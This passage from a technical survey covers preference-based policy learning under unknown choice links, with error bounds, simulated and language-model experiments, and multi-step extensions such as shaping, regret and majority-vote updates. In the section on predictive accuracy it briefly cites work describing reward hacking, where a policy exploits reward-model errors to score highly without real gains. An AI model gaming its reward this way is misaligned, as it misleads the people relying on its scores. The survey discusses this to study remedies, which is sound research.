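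This goes further than RSPO, which still learns a full index. But the bandit learner only has to identify the better action, and that information is not enough to divide a divergence budget between prompts.

### Comparing the learners

PSPO, OSPO and RSPO all assume that the best policy is among those searched, that the same link applies to every prompt, and that the data cover the responses the reference policy can produce. If developers didn't draw the two responses independently from the reference policy, they can reweight the comparisons. For example, a pair counts double if the reference policy would produce it twice as often as it appears in the data.

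If the best policy is not among those being searched, each method returns the policy that does best on its own objective, and the three may return different policies. The guarantees in the table also assume that training finds the best value of the objective, which gradient methods on a neural network may not do.

| Method | What it estimates besides the policy | Further assumptions | Guarantee |
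|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | Logistic link | Finds the best policy with enough data if the link is right |
| PSPO | An increasing curve for each policy | Assumption 4; no single index value has positive probability | Converges to the best policy, at an unknown speed |
| OSPO | The choice probability at each index value | Assumption 5; a smooth, strictly increasing link; separate data to fix the sign | Converges at a known speed, with only a second-order effect from regression errors |
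| RSPO, exact | Nothing | Assumption 5; a link with bounded, positive slope; true index values spread over an interval without gaps | Converges at a known speed, which can be slower than OSPO's |
| PoP-DPO | Nothing | Symmetric link | None under an unknown link |

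## How errors in the learned index become errors in the policy

Every index learned from a finite dataset contains some error. Part of this error is harmless, because shifting the implicit reward at a prompt, or rescaling it everywhere, does not change the best policy within the budget. Kallus measures the error that remains after the shift and rescaling that reduce it most, and proves that the error in the policy is at most a constant times this remaining error.

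### A distance that ignores shifts and scale

Let h* be the implicit reward of the best policy and h the learned one. Kallus defines the distance ρ(h) by

ρ(h)² = min over a > 0 of E_x [ min over b(x) of Σ π_ref(y | x) · (a·h(x, y) − b(x) − h*(x, y))² ]

where E_x is the average over prompts and the sum runs over responses. Each prompt has its own shift b(x), but all prompts share the multiplier a.

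For the prompt with rewards 0, 1 and 2, an even reference policy and a budget of 0.266, the temperature β is 1, so h* equals the rewards up to a shift. If a learner returns 0, 1 and 4, centring gives −1, 0, 1 for the truth and −1.67, −0.67, 2.33 for the estimate. The best multiplier is 0.46, which turns the estimate into −0.77, −0.31, 1.08. The remaining errors are 0.23, −0.31 and 0.08, with a root mean square of 0.226.

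The table gives the distance for four estimates. The policy error, which can be at most 2, is the sum of the absolute differences in probability from the best policy.

| Learned implicit reward | Distance ρ | Policy within the budget | Policy error | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 0.226 | 0.124, 0.190, 0.686 | 0.11 | 0.013 |
| 0, 99, 100 | 0.402 | 0.040, 0.474, 0.486 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
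| 2, 1, 0 | 0.816 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

No estimate can be further away than the one in the last row. This is because a multiplier close to zero flattens any estimate, and the distance is then the spread of h*.

Sharing the multiplier matters when there are several prompts. In the earlier example, two equally common prompts each have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and a learner doubles the values for one of them. No single multiplier corrects both estimates. The best shared multiplier is 0.6, which leaves a distance of 0.258.

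### From the index to the policy

Theorem 2 in Kallus says that some constant C satisfies

policy error ≤ C · ρ(h)

for every policy in the search, once β has the value that meets the budget. He weights each difference in probability by how often the reference policy produces the response. With 1,000 equally likely responses, that measure could never exceed 0.002, so a bound on it would mean little. But his proof also covers the unweighted sum in the table.

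The proof first replaces h with its best shifted and rescaled version, which doesn't change the policy and leaves a root-mean-square error of about ρ.

Under KL divergence with β fixed, the log of the policy's ratio to the reference is h/β minus a normalising term for each prompt. An error in h is therefore divided by β in the log-ratio. Normalisation can enlarge the resulting error by at most a factor of the square root of the largest ratio divided by the smallest.

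However, h and h* usually need different values of β to meet the same budget. Under KL, the divergence changes with β at a rate of −Var(h)/β³, where the variance is over responses drawn from the policy. In the example this rate is −0.42, so if an error in h changes the divergence by 0.01, β must change by about 0.024 to compensate. Kallus shows that the rate is bounded away from zero for every h close to h*, so the correction to β is at most proportional to the error.

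The last step turns log-ratios back into probabilities, which multiplies the error by at most the largest ratio of policy to reference. These steps require h to be close to h*. When h is not close to h*, the inequality still holds for a large enough C, because the policy error cannot exceed 2.

Lost reward shrinks faster than the policy error. A policy's penalised objective is below the maximum by β times the policy's divergence from the best policy. If both policies use the whole budget, their penalties are equal, so the shortfall is entirely in reward. When the policy error is small, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the lost reward to about a quarter.

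### What makes the constant large

The distance gives little weight to responses that the reference policy rarely produces, but the best policy may produce them often. Suppose the reference policy gives a bland answer 98% of the time and each of two good answers 1% of the time, while the best policy gives the three answers 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. A learner that swaps the two good answers returns a policy with 40%, 10% and 50%. Its distance is 0.22, about the same as for the estimate 0, 1, 4 in the table, but its policy error is 0.8, compared with 0.11 for that estimate.

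A root-mean-square error of r allows an error of up to r/√ε at a response with reference probability ε. Theorem 2 therefore assumes that every response the reference can produce has probability at least ε. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 50%, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, which makes 1/√ε about 10¹⁵. For long text, the theorem's constant may be far too large to give a useful guarantee with any realistic amount of data. With a very small budget, by contrast, the policy changes almost linearly with the implicit reward, and the policy error is at most about twice ρ.

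The theorem also requires that every implicit reward in the search can use up the budget. This excludes the reference policy, because its implicit reward is constant.

A mismatch between the data and the reference policy also increases the error, because the learners fit the comparisons in the dataset, whereas ρ averages over the reference policy's responses. If some pairs are 100 times rarer in the data than under the reference policy, the root-mean-square error can be ten times larger under the reference policy than in the data. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds a related effect in RLHF when users have differing preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it attributes much of the loss to this mismatch, and in one representative regime the loss grows in proportion to a bound on the log-ratio between the two distributions.

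### How quickly each learner improves

The rates depend on how flexible the policy class is. Kallus measures this by how many indices are needed for every index in the class to be within a distance ε of at least one of them. In a simple class, such as a model with a fixed number of parameters, halving ε multiplies this number by a fixed factor, a case he writes as p = 0. In a more flexible class, the logarithm of the number grows like ε^(−p), so halving ε multiplies the logarithm by 2^p. For smooth functions, p is the number of inputs divided by the number of bounded derivatives, so functions of 20 variables with ten bounded derivatives have p = 2.

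With n comparisons, the distance for OSPO shrinks like n^(−1/2) when p = 0 and like n^(−1/(2+p)) when p is between 0 and 2, ignoring logarithmic factors. When p is above 2, the calculation in the proof gives n^(−1/(2p)).

For RSPO, the complexity of the class depends on how many different rankings it can produce. A small change in the index can reverse many comparisons between nearly equal values. If index values have a bounded density, a root-mean-square change of u can reverse a fraction of up to about u^(2/3) of the pairs. Approximating the rankings to within ε therefore requires approximating the index to within about ε^(3/2), which raises the complexity exponent from p to 3p/2.

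| Complexity exponent p | OSPO's rate | RSPO's rate | Extra data for OSPO to halve its error | Extra data for RSPO to halve its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 4 times |
| 1 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/6) | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/12) | 16 times | 4,096 times |

Kallus uses p = 2 to illustrate how much slower RSPO can be. The rates are upper bounds on the error, so they do not prove that RSPO needs 4,096 times the data to halve it. The gap also narrows under a stricter measure of complexity, which requires the approximating indices to be within ε at every comparison, not just on average. The exponent for rankings then stays at p. For smooth functions, p is the same under both measures, so RSPO's rate at p = 2 improves to n^(−1/8), and halving the bound takes 256 times the data.

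A weakness of OSPO's rate is that it assumes the regression estimating choice probabilities is accurate enough. Kallus proves that fitting a line or polynomial around each point is accurate enough, but only for classes with p = 0. For the flexible classes in the last two rows of the table, this accuracy remains an assumption.

PSPO's learned index converges to the best one, after rescaling, as the data grow, but the proof gives no rate. Any index that stays a given distance from the best one after rescaling has a lower expected log-likelihood, so enough data will reveal the difference. The proof doesn't bound how much lower the log-likelihood is, so it doesn't show how many comparisons are enough. For OSPO and RSPO, Assumption 5 supplies such a bound by requiring the loss in their objectives to be at least proportional to the square of the distance. For OSPO, the constant of proportionality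 includes the square of the link's smallest slope, so halving that slope cuts the guaranteed loss to a quarter and makes a wrong index harder to detect.

### Error from setting the temperature

Choosing β on a sample of m prompts adds a separate error to the policy. Kallus bounds it, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

(c/v) · √(log(m/δ)/m)

where c is a constant and v is the average variance of the learned implicit reward under the reference policy. The learned policy is already fixed at this stage, so the flexibility of the class does not slow the rate.

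Suppose the divergence varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over 64 prompts estimates the mean divergence to within about 0.025. In the three-response example, an error of that size moves β by 0.06 and causes a policy error of about 0.03. With 2,000 prompts, the policy error would be about 0.006. Both policy errors are small compared with the errors in the table.

### Simulated choices

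In the first of his two experiments, Kallus represented each prompt by 20 random numbers and gave it ten responses, which the reference policy chose equally often. He used a randomly chosen neural network, the teacher, to define the true reward of a response as ten times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the reference policy's. Each learner trained a network of the same design, with about 2,000 parameters, on 1,000 comparisons. He repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each of seven links, from the logistic curve to the mixture of two logistic curves at its largest shift, and compared the average rewards at a budget of 0.2.

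All the methods performed well with the logistic link. As the shift grew, DPO and PoP-DPO, the practical version of RSPO, earned less reward. OSPO did best throughout. PSPO earned less than OSPO, but its reward stayed almost the same across the links.

Kallus attributes PSPO's slight decline to the data, not to a wrong link. With the logistic link, a reward difference of 0.5 gives the better response an 88% chance of being preferred. At the largest shift, the same difference gives it only a 51% chance, so comparisons between similar responses carry almost no information for any method.

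OSPO's strong results support the theory, but two features of the experiment favour the link-free methods. The teacher and the learners share a design, so the best policy is essentially among those searched. The same link also applies to every prompt. The experiment tests what happens when the link is wrong but the other main assumptions hold. DPO's link is correct in the logistic case, so any lead OSPO has there must have a cause other than a wrong link. Differences in how the methods train may explain it.

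### A small language model

In the second experiment, Kallus fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with scored responses, to get the reference policy. He generated two responses to each of 5,000 prompts and scored them with a Skywork reward model, a larger network that he treated as the true reward. He then simulated choices from the scores, using the same family of shifted links, and trained each method on the choices alone.

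At a budget of 0.5, the methods earned similar rewards when the link was logistic. As the link moved away from logistic, DPO again deteriorated, and the three link-free methods deteriorated less. This time PoP-DPO was the most stable of the three, while OSPO and PSPO gave noisier results, which Kallus attributes to their more intricate training. PoP-DPO is the only one of the three without a guarantee under an unknown link, so its stability suggests that ease of training can matter more than the theoretical rate.

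Kallus asks readers to treat these results as qualitative because the experiment is small, with only four repetitions. The 64 evaluation prompts came from the same set as the training prompts, so the results don't show how well the policies handle new prompts. When no tested β reached the divergence budget, he used the policy whose divergence was closest to it, so some methods may have been allowed more divergence than others.

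The experiment shows that a wrong link can harm a language model trained in the usual way. It can't test whether the Skywork scores reflect what people value, or whether real choices follow a single link.

### Predictive accuracy and policy quality

How often a learned reward gives the chosen response the higher score is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. In the three-response example, suppose people choose according to a logistic link and each pair appears equally often. An implicit reward of 0, 99 and 100 agrees with 78% of choices, the most any reward can achieve, but loses 0.13 of reward within the budget. An implicit reward of 0.01, 0 and 1 puts the two worse responses in the wrong order and agrees with only 63% of choices, yet it loses only 0.04.

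The distance ρ is about 0.4 for both estimates, so it does not separate them either. The reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, so ρ weights errors on them equally. The best policy gives the top two responses 91% of the probability, so failing to tell them apart increases the loss more than confusing the bottom two. Weighting errors by the best policy's probabilities would give distances of 0.42 and 0.26, which are in the same order as the losses.

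*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for a network that learns from noisy rewards instead of comparisons, where the true reward depends on a single unknown direction in the input. Its measure of error also ignores a constant shift, but weights errors by the policy that the learned reward produces. Lowering the temperature β allows a higher reward, but it also concentrates the policy on high-scoring outputs, where the paper's bound on the error grows exponentially in 1/β. The paper therefore derives a limited range of temperatures at which the gain in reward outweighs the effect of learning error.

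The direction of an error also matters, because overestimating a response can lose more reward than underestimating it by the same amount. If the learner overestimates the worst of the three responses by 2, its implicit rewards are 2, 1 and 2. The policy then gives the worst response 48% of the probability and loses 0.58 of reward. Underestimating the same response by 2 loses only 0.03. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model and earns high scores without real gains in quality. The paper notes that a natural remedy is to lower the reward wherever the model is uncertain. This accepts some underestimates to avoid the more harmful overestimates.

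More comparisons help, but perhaps slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measures how much true reward a policy gains when it optimises a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons. For each number, the main experiment takes the highest gain across different strengths of optimisation. This gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. The same pattern appears when the policy has the exponential form that a KL penalty produces. The faster rates in Kallus are consistent with this result because they describe how a policy approaches the best one at a fixed budget, which limits the possible gain, while here the strength of optimisation can vary.

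Some errors can be useful during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses policy gradient methods, which change the policy in small steps towards outputs with higher rewards. A policy trained this way can stall around mediocre outputs, and an error in the reward can prevent this. Errors cannot help in the setting of Theorem 2. The theorem compares policies that are already optimal for their implicit rewards, and no policy within the budget can do better than the one that is optimal for the true reward.

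## Tasks with many steps

So far, each prompt has needed only one response. In a long conversation, a game or a robot's journey, each action changes the situation the system faces next, and chance often affects the result. Comparisons can then leave more of the reward function undetermined. Much of this extra ambiguity does not affect which policy is best, but when outcomes are random, finding the best policy requires more than a ranking of outcomes.

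### Changing the reward at every step

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action a in a state s. The next state s′ is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the step earns a reward r(s, a, s′). A trajectory is a full run of states and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, often with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 once for every earlier step. A policy gives a probability to each action in each state, and the best policy has the highest average return.

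Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot and has to reach a customer, where the task ends. Driving there directly gives a reward of 3. The robot can also drive to a bridge, for a reward of −1, and then on to the customer, for a reward of 5. Without discounting, the bridge route has a return of 4, so the best policy is to take the bridge.

Potential shaping changes the reward of every step in this task but not the best policy. Choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state, with zero for any state that ends the task. Then replace the reward with

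r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The table shows the robot's rewards under two choices of potential.

| | Original reward | Φ = 2 at depot, 5 at bridge | Φ = 4 at depot, 5 at bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Depot to bridge | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bridge to customer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of direct road | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Return of bridge route | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The bridge's potential is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. Only the depot's potential remains, and it lowers both returns by the same amount. Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the best policies in every Markov decision process. In a one-step task, potential shaping reduces to a prompt-wise shift.

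Other changes to the reward also leave the best policy the same. For example, the reward for the direct road could fall from 3 to −100, and the robot would still take the bridge. When an action has several possible outcomes, moving reward from one outcome to another doesn't change the best policy either, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. This holds only while the odds of the outcomes stay the same.

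### What comparisons of trajectories reveal

Skalse and colleagues worked out, for several kinds of comparison, which changes to the reward cannot be detected even with unlimited data. Some of their results concern whole trajectories, and others concern segments, which are shorter stretches of a trajectory. In the noisy cases, they assume that the probability of a person choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in return, with known steepness.

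| What people compare | Changes to the reward that the choices cannot reveal | Do the choices fix the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length, logistic noise | Rewards of steps that can never happen | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, logistic noise | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards of steps the system can never reach | Yes |
| Segments of any length, no noise | Always a change of scale; in some tasks, any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero | Not always |
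| Whole trajectories, no noise | At least shaping, as above, and a change of scale | Not always |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, no noise | Shaping, as above, and a change of scale | Yes |

Noisy comparisons of segments determine the reward almost completely because the segments can differ in length and can even be empty. An empty segment has a return of zero, so comparing it with a single step reveals that step's reward, not just how it differs from another step's. Comparisons of whole trajectories do not allow this. They cannot detect potential shaping if all the trajectories start in the same state, because shaping then changes every return by the same amount. If the trajectories start in different states, shaping goes undetected only when those states have equal potentials.

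The logistic results rely on knowing the link. Without noise, choices again reveal only an order, this time of the returns. If each action has only one possible outcome, the order of whole trajectories is enough, because the best policy follows the highest-ranked trajectory from each starting state. But when outcomes are random, a policy produces a mixture of good and bad trajectories, and comparing two mixtures requires knowing how much better one trajectory is than another. In the last row of the table, this information comes from asking people to compare the mixtures themselves, as in classical expected utility theory.

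### Three ways in which summed rewards fail

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the usual assumption that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. It gives counterexamples in which even unlimited comparisons do not determine the best policy.

In one case involving chance, a safe action earns 0, while a risky action earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action averages 0.5 if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so it is better than the safe action only with the larger prize. People who always choose the higher reward rank the prize above 0 and 0 above −10 in both cases, so their choices are the same for either prize.

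Noisy choices would reveal the better action in this example even with an unknown link, provided the link is symmetric and strictly increasing. If the prize is above 10, people choose it over safety more often than they choose safety over the loss. This works only because the odds are even. If the risky action won 40% of the time, it would be worth taking only for a prize above 15. The developer would then need to know whether one reward gap is more than 1.5 times the other, which the order of the gaps does not show. For a single response with a certain reward, a developer needs such ratios only when dividing a divergence budget, but with random outcomes, even a policy that maximises reward alone depends on them.

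Another counterexample involves no randomness, only segments of fixed length. Suppose the robot's direct road earns −10 and every other step earns −1. The two-step bridge route returns −2, so it is best. If people compare single steps without noise, they prefer every other step to the direct road and are indifferent among the other steps. They would make the same choices if every other step earned −6, but then the bridge route would return −12 and the direct road would be better.

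Noise does not fully solve this problem. Subtracting 9 from the reward of every step leaves the differences between single steps unchanged, so people choose between them as before under any link. But the direct road now has a return of −19 and the bridge route has a return of −20, because the bridge route takes two steps and so loses 9 twice. Knox and colleagues show that such a shift can change the best policy whenever trajectories from the same state can have different lengths and people only compare segments of equal length. In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the goal, adding 2 to every reward would make the best policy never reach the goal. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing comparisons between segments of different lengths.

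Comparisons of single steps also cannot reveal the discount factor γ, because γ does not affect the reward of a single step. The best route can still depend on γ. With the robot's original rewards, the bridge route has a discounted return of −1 + 5γ and the direct road has a return of 3, so the bridge is better only if γ is above 0.8.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge segments by their summed rewards. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the segment ends before the crash. In the other segment, a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher sum because only the second includes a penalty, for the scrape, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

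They propose that people prefer the segment with less regret. Let V*(s) be the highest average return available from state s. If the outcomes are certain, then

regret = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards in the segment + V*(last state)]

Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the goal is reached. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The steps towards the goal have zero regret, while the steps away have a regret of 4 because they waste two steps and add two more to the journey. If outcomes are random, the regret of each step is instead the gap between V* and the average return from taking the chosen action and acting optimally afterwards, so people don't judge a good decision as worse because of bad luck.

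Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret identify the best policies. A segment's regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. The segments that no other segment beats are therefore exactly those made up of optimal actions. If the data include every segment, these unbeaten segments reveal the best actions in every state. The proof requires that a segment with lower regret wins more than half the time and that segments with equal regret tie. The function linking regret to choice probabilities can therefore be unknown, and choices can even be free of noise. In the example with a prize of 11, people would favour the risky action even after seeing it lose.

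The judges' choices reveal the best policy because the judges already know which actions are best, which makes the result less surprising. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less plausible when people lack expertise. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a judge who doesn't know the best policy can't estimate regret. They instead assume that people add up the rewards in a segment and roughly estimate how well the policy they are watching would do afterwards.

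Some evidence suggests that regret describes people's preferences better than summed rewards do. Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare short segments from a delivery game on a grid, with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. However, the game's outcomes were certain, so the data do not show whether people overlook bad luck, as the model predicts.

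*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two models make the same predictions if both segments start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and run to the end of the task. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories partly to avoid a mismatch with human judgments, but notes that this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve the credit.

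### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The usual method assumes that people compare segments by summed reward. It fits a number to each step so that the sums over two segments predict which one people choose. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret, these numbers approximate the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is the negative of a step's regret, so it is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other.

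A policy that maximises the sum of the true advantages is still a best policy. For the robot, the highest possible return is 4 from the depot and 5 from the bridge, and using these values as potentials gives the shaped rewards in the last column of the earlier table. These shaped rewards are exactly the advantages, so using the advantages as rewards is potential shaping. It also makes the task easier to learn, because the best action in every state now has the highest immediate reward. The discount factor used in training no longer matters, since the best achievable future return is always zero.

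The developer learns the right policy from these numbers but misunderstands why it is right, because the numbers don't correctly describe what people value. The drive from the bridge to the customer gets a reward of 0, although it is the most valuable step in the task, with a true reward of 5.

Knox and colleagues reinterpret the training of chat models. Developers often learn a reward for single replies and then train the model to maximise it one reply at a time, ignoring later turns. This is hard to justify if the learned scores are rewards. If they are advantages, each score already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. Treating the scores as advantages therefore explains the same code more coherently, although it does not establish that people judge replies by regret.

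Errors in the learned advantages can do more damage. Equal-length comparisons do not determine the advantages' overall level, so the learned values may all be too high or too low. Suppose the robot can also drive back from the bridge to the depot for a reward of −1. This step has an advantage of −2, so a round trip from the depot to the bridge and back totals −2. If the learned values are all 1.5 too high, the round trip totals +1, and a policy that maximises the total will repeat the trip forever. Picking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state would avoid this, because the error raises all the values in a state equally.

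The two ways of using the learned advantages performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. Knox and colleagues recommend including segments that continue past the end of the task with zero reward, which brings the learned advantages closer to the right level. They warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task often remains.

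### Improving a policy by majority vote

DPO doesn't extend to tasks with random outcomes. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, point out that such methods rely on a formula for the best policy that holds only for single responses or tasks without randomness. In those cases, the log-ratios of the policy to the reference policy add up over a trajectory to its return divided by β, apart from a term for the starting state. With random outcomes, the log-ratios reflect how good each action was on average, but the return also depends on luck.

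Zhang and Ying's method avoids the formula and the reward altogether. It asks only which of two similar policies is better, and then moves the current policy in that direction. Let θ be the list of the policy's parameters. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction v, and form a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
2. Run both policies to get a batch of D trajectories from each.
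3. Ask a judge which batch is better on average.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are N votes.
5. If the second policy wins the majority, add αv to θ, where α is the step size. If it loses, subtract αv.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, and the slope of the average return is 3 in the first and 4 in the second. The direction v = (1, −0.5) changes the average return at a rate of 3 × 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = 1, so the second policy is slightly better and the method moves along v. If it had drawn (−1, 0.5) instead, the second policy would have lost, and the method would have moved the opposite way, again along (1, −0.5). This is far from the steepest direction, (3, 4), but it still increases the average return. Averaged over all random directions, the correct steps point exactly in the steepest direction.

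The vote determines only the sign of the step, so the method doesn't require an estimate of how much better the winner is. ZPG, an earlier method by Zhang and Ying, had to estimate this difference in return by applying the inverse of an assumed link function to the share of votes.

The theory assumes that the judge compares the average returns of the batches through one unknown link. The link must be strictly increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero. The average return must also change smoothly with the parameters. Unlike the methods in Kallus, this method doesn't require realizability or his Assumption 4. But each vote concerns two particular policies, so the method needs new trajectories and votes after every update and can't learn from an existing dataset of comparisons.

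Under these assumptions, and with a suitable choice of μ and α, Zhang and Ying bound the average slope that remains at a randomly chosen update. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

√d · [ √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D ]

Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of a trajectory, T the number of updates and σ′(0) the slope of the link function at zero. The limit of distinguishability, ε_D, is roughly how much better one policy must be for the votes to favour it reliably. Halving the first term takes four times as many updates, and halving the second takes 16 times as many votes per update. The last term shrinks only with larger batches.

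Even when all three terms vanish, the method only guarantees a stationary policy, meaning that no small change to the policy improves its average return to first order. This policy may be far from the best one. Zhang and Ying say that a global guarantee would need further conditions, such as convexity, which neural networks usually violate. The method doesn't require knowing the link, but it doesn't guarantee the best policy, unlike Kallus's methods, which do so for single responses under their own assumptions.

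### Simulated robots

Zhang and Ying tested the method on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each policy was a network with about 6,000 parameters, already trained to imitate an expert. Every update used one trajectory from each policy and the votes of 101 simulated judges, whose votes followed either a logistic or a linear link function. The table gives the return after 1,000 updates, averaged over 50 repetitions.

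| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

ZPG, DPO and the reward model all assumed a logistic link. ZPG was slightly ahead when that assumption was correct, but Sign-SZPO did better when it was wrong. Sign-SZPO's lead was clear on HalfCheetah, while on Hopper the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. Zhang and Ying explain that under the wrong link, ZPG's steps still go in the right direction but are the wrong size.

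Assuming the wrong link accounts for only part of the decline in the linear columns. The evolution strategy assumes no link and keeps whichever policy the judges prefer, yet its return on Hopper fell by 415. The linear judges were also noisier. In HalfCheetah, a trajectory with a return 100 higher wins 57% of individual votes under the logistic link and 55% under the linear one, so a majority of 101 judges picks it about 93% and 84% of the time, respectively.

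These tasks also involve little chance, so they hardly test whether votes on single trajectories favour the right policy. Zhang and Ying ran another experiment on a five-by-five grid where random disturbances often changed the chosen move. Sign-SZPO did about as well as the best of the other methods when those methods assumed the right link, and better than most of them when they assumed the wrong one. ZPG again reached a similar return, but more slowly. All the judges were simulated, and Zhang and Ying leave tests with people to future work.

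### When votes favour the worse policy

Suppose policy A always earns a return of 1, while policy B earns 0 in 60% of trajectories and 4 in the other 40%. B is better because its average return is 1.6. But if a judge sees one trajectory from each policy and always picks the higher return, A wins 60% of the time. Taking the majority over more comparisons makes this error more likely, and with 101 comparisons the majority favours A about 98% of the time.

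Noise in the judge's choices can correct this. With the standard logistic link, a judge chooses B's failures over A 27% of the time and B's successes 95% of the time, so B wins 54% of comparisons. B loses its majority once the link is about 1.6 times as steep, and wins only 47% when it is twice as steep. With a linear link wide enough to cover all the differences, the share of votes depends only on the difference in average return, so the better policy always wins.

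A more discerning judge is therefore not always better. A steeper link makes each vote more reliable when outcomes are certain, but it discards information about how large a win or loss was. Deciding each pair of trajectories by a panel's majority vote has the same effect. If the panel has 101 people with the standard logistic link, B's failures almost always lose and its successes almost always win, so B's share falls from 54% back to about 40%.

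Zhang and Ying use a similar example to show that the limit of distinguishability can be large. One policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise earns 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. Its average reward is 1 + ε, so it is better for any positive ε. But with a judge who never errs, it wins most comparisons only if ε is above 0.375. With a standard logistic link, ε must be above 0.277.

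Larger batches help because luck averages out. The table shows how often B beats A when the judge compares batches and always picks the one with the higher average return.

| Trajectories in each batch | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that B wins | 40% | 64% | 83% | 99% |

Zhang and Ying prove that the limit of distinguishability is at most about H/√D, where H is also the highest possible return. Halving this bound therefore takes batches four times as large. The bound is conservative: with returns between 0 and 4 and a difference of 0.6, their proof would require batches of at least about 2,000 trajectories, but B would win most votes with far smaller batches.

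The improvement depends on the judge being able to average returns. In a batch of two, B often has one success and one failure. The judge has to recognise that 4 and 0 average to 2, which is better than two returns of 1. A judge who only counted wins would call it a tie, with one win for each side. Comparing batches therefore helps because the judge has to consider how much better one outcome is than another, which is the information missing from a ranking of single trajectories. Zhang and Ying doubt that people can do this accurately for large batches and would prefer smaller ones. With batches of 50 conversations, for example, a person would have to judge the average quality of each batch and then compare the two, and even the first step would be hard.

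Long trajectories are harder to compare, so Assmus and colleagues have people compare short segments. Their method, SP3O, also replaces random perturbations with gradients, because methods that try random directions tend to learn slowly in large networks. It outperformed ZPG and online DPO in most of their tests on simulated robots and a language model. But like ZPG, it uses a logistic link to convert vote shares into differences in return, so it depends on that link being correct.

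## When the policy cannot be learned either

Developers can learn the best policy without identifying the reward only if people's choices show how large the reward differences are. Some datasets lack this information. From others, developers can extract it only by making assumptions that may be false, such as that the same link function applies to every comparison.

### Comparisons that record only the winner

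*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always select the model a developer likes most using only ordinal comparisons, which record which response is better but not by how much. In the paper's example, model A removes a dangerous error from a medical answer, while model B slightly improves the answers to two other prompts. Model B wins on two of the three prompts. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements 0.2 each, model A is far better.

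For the proof, suppose only two models are available, and they differ at two prompts. The first model gives the better response to prompt 1, and the second gives the better response to prompt 2. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers the first model and the other prefers the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the model they like less. More comparisons would not help, because the two developers' answers would still match.

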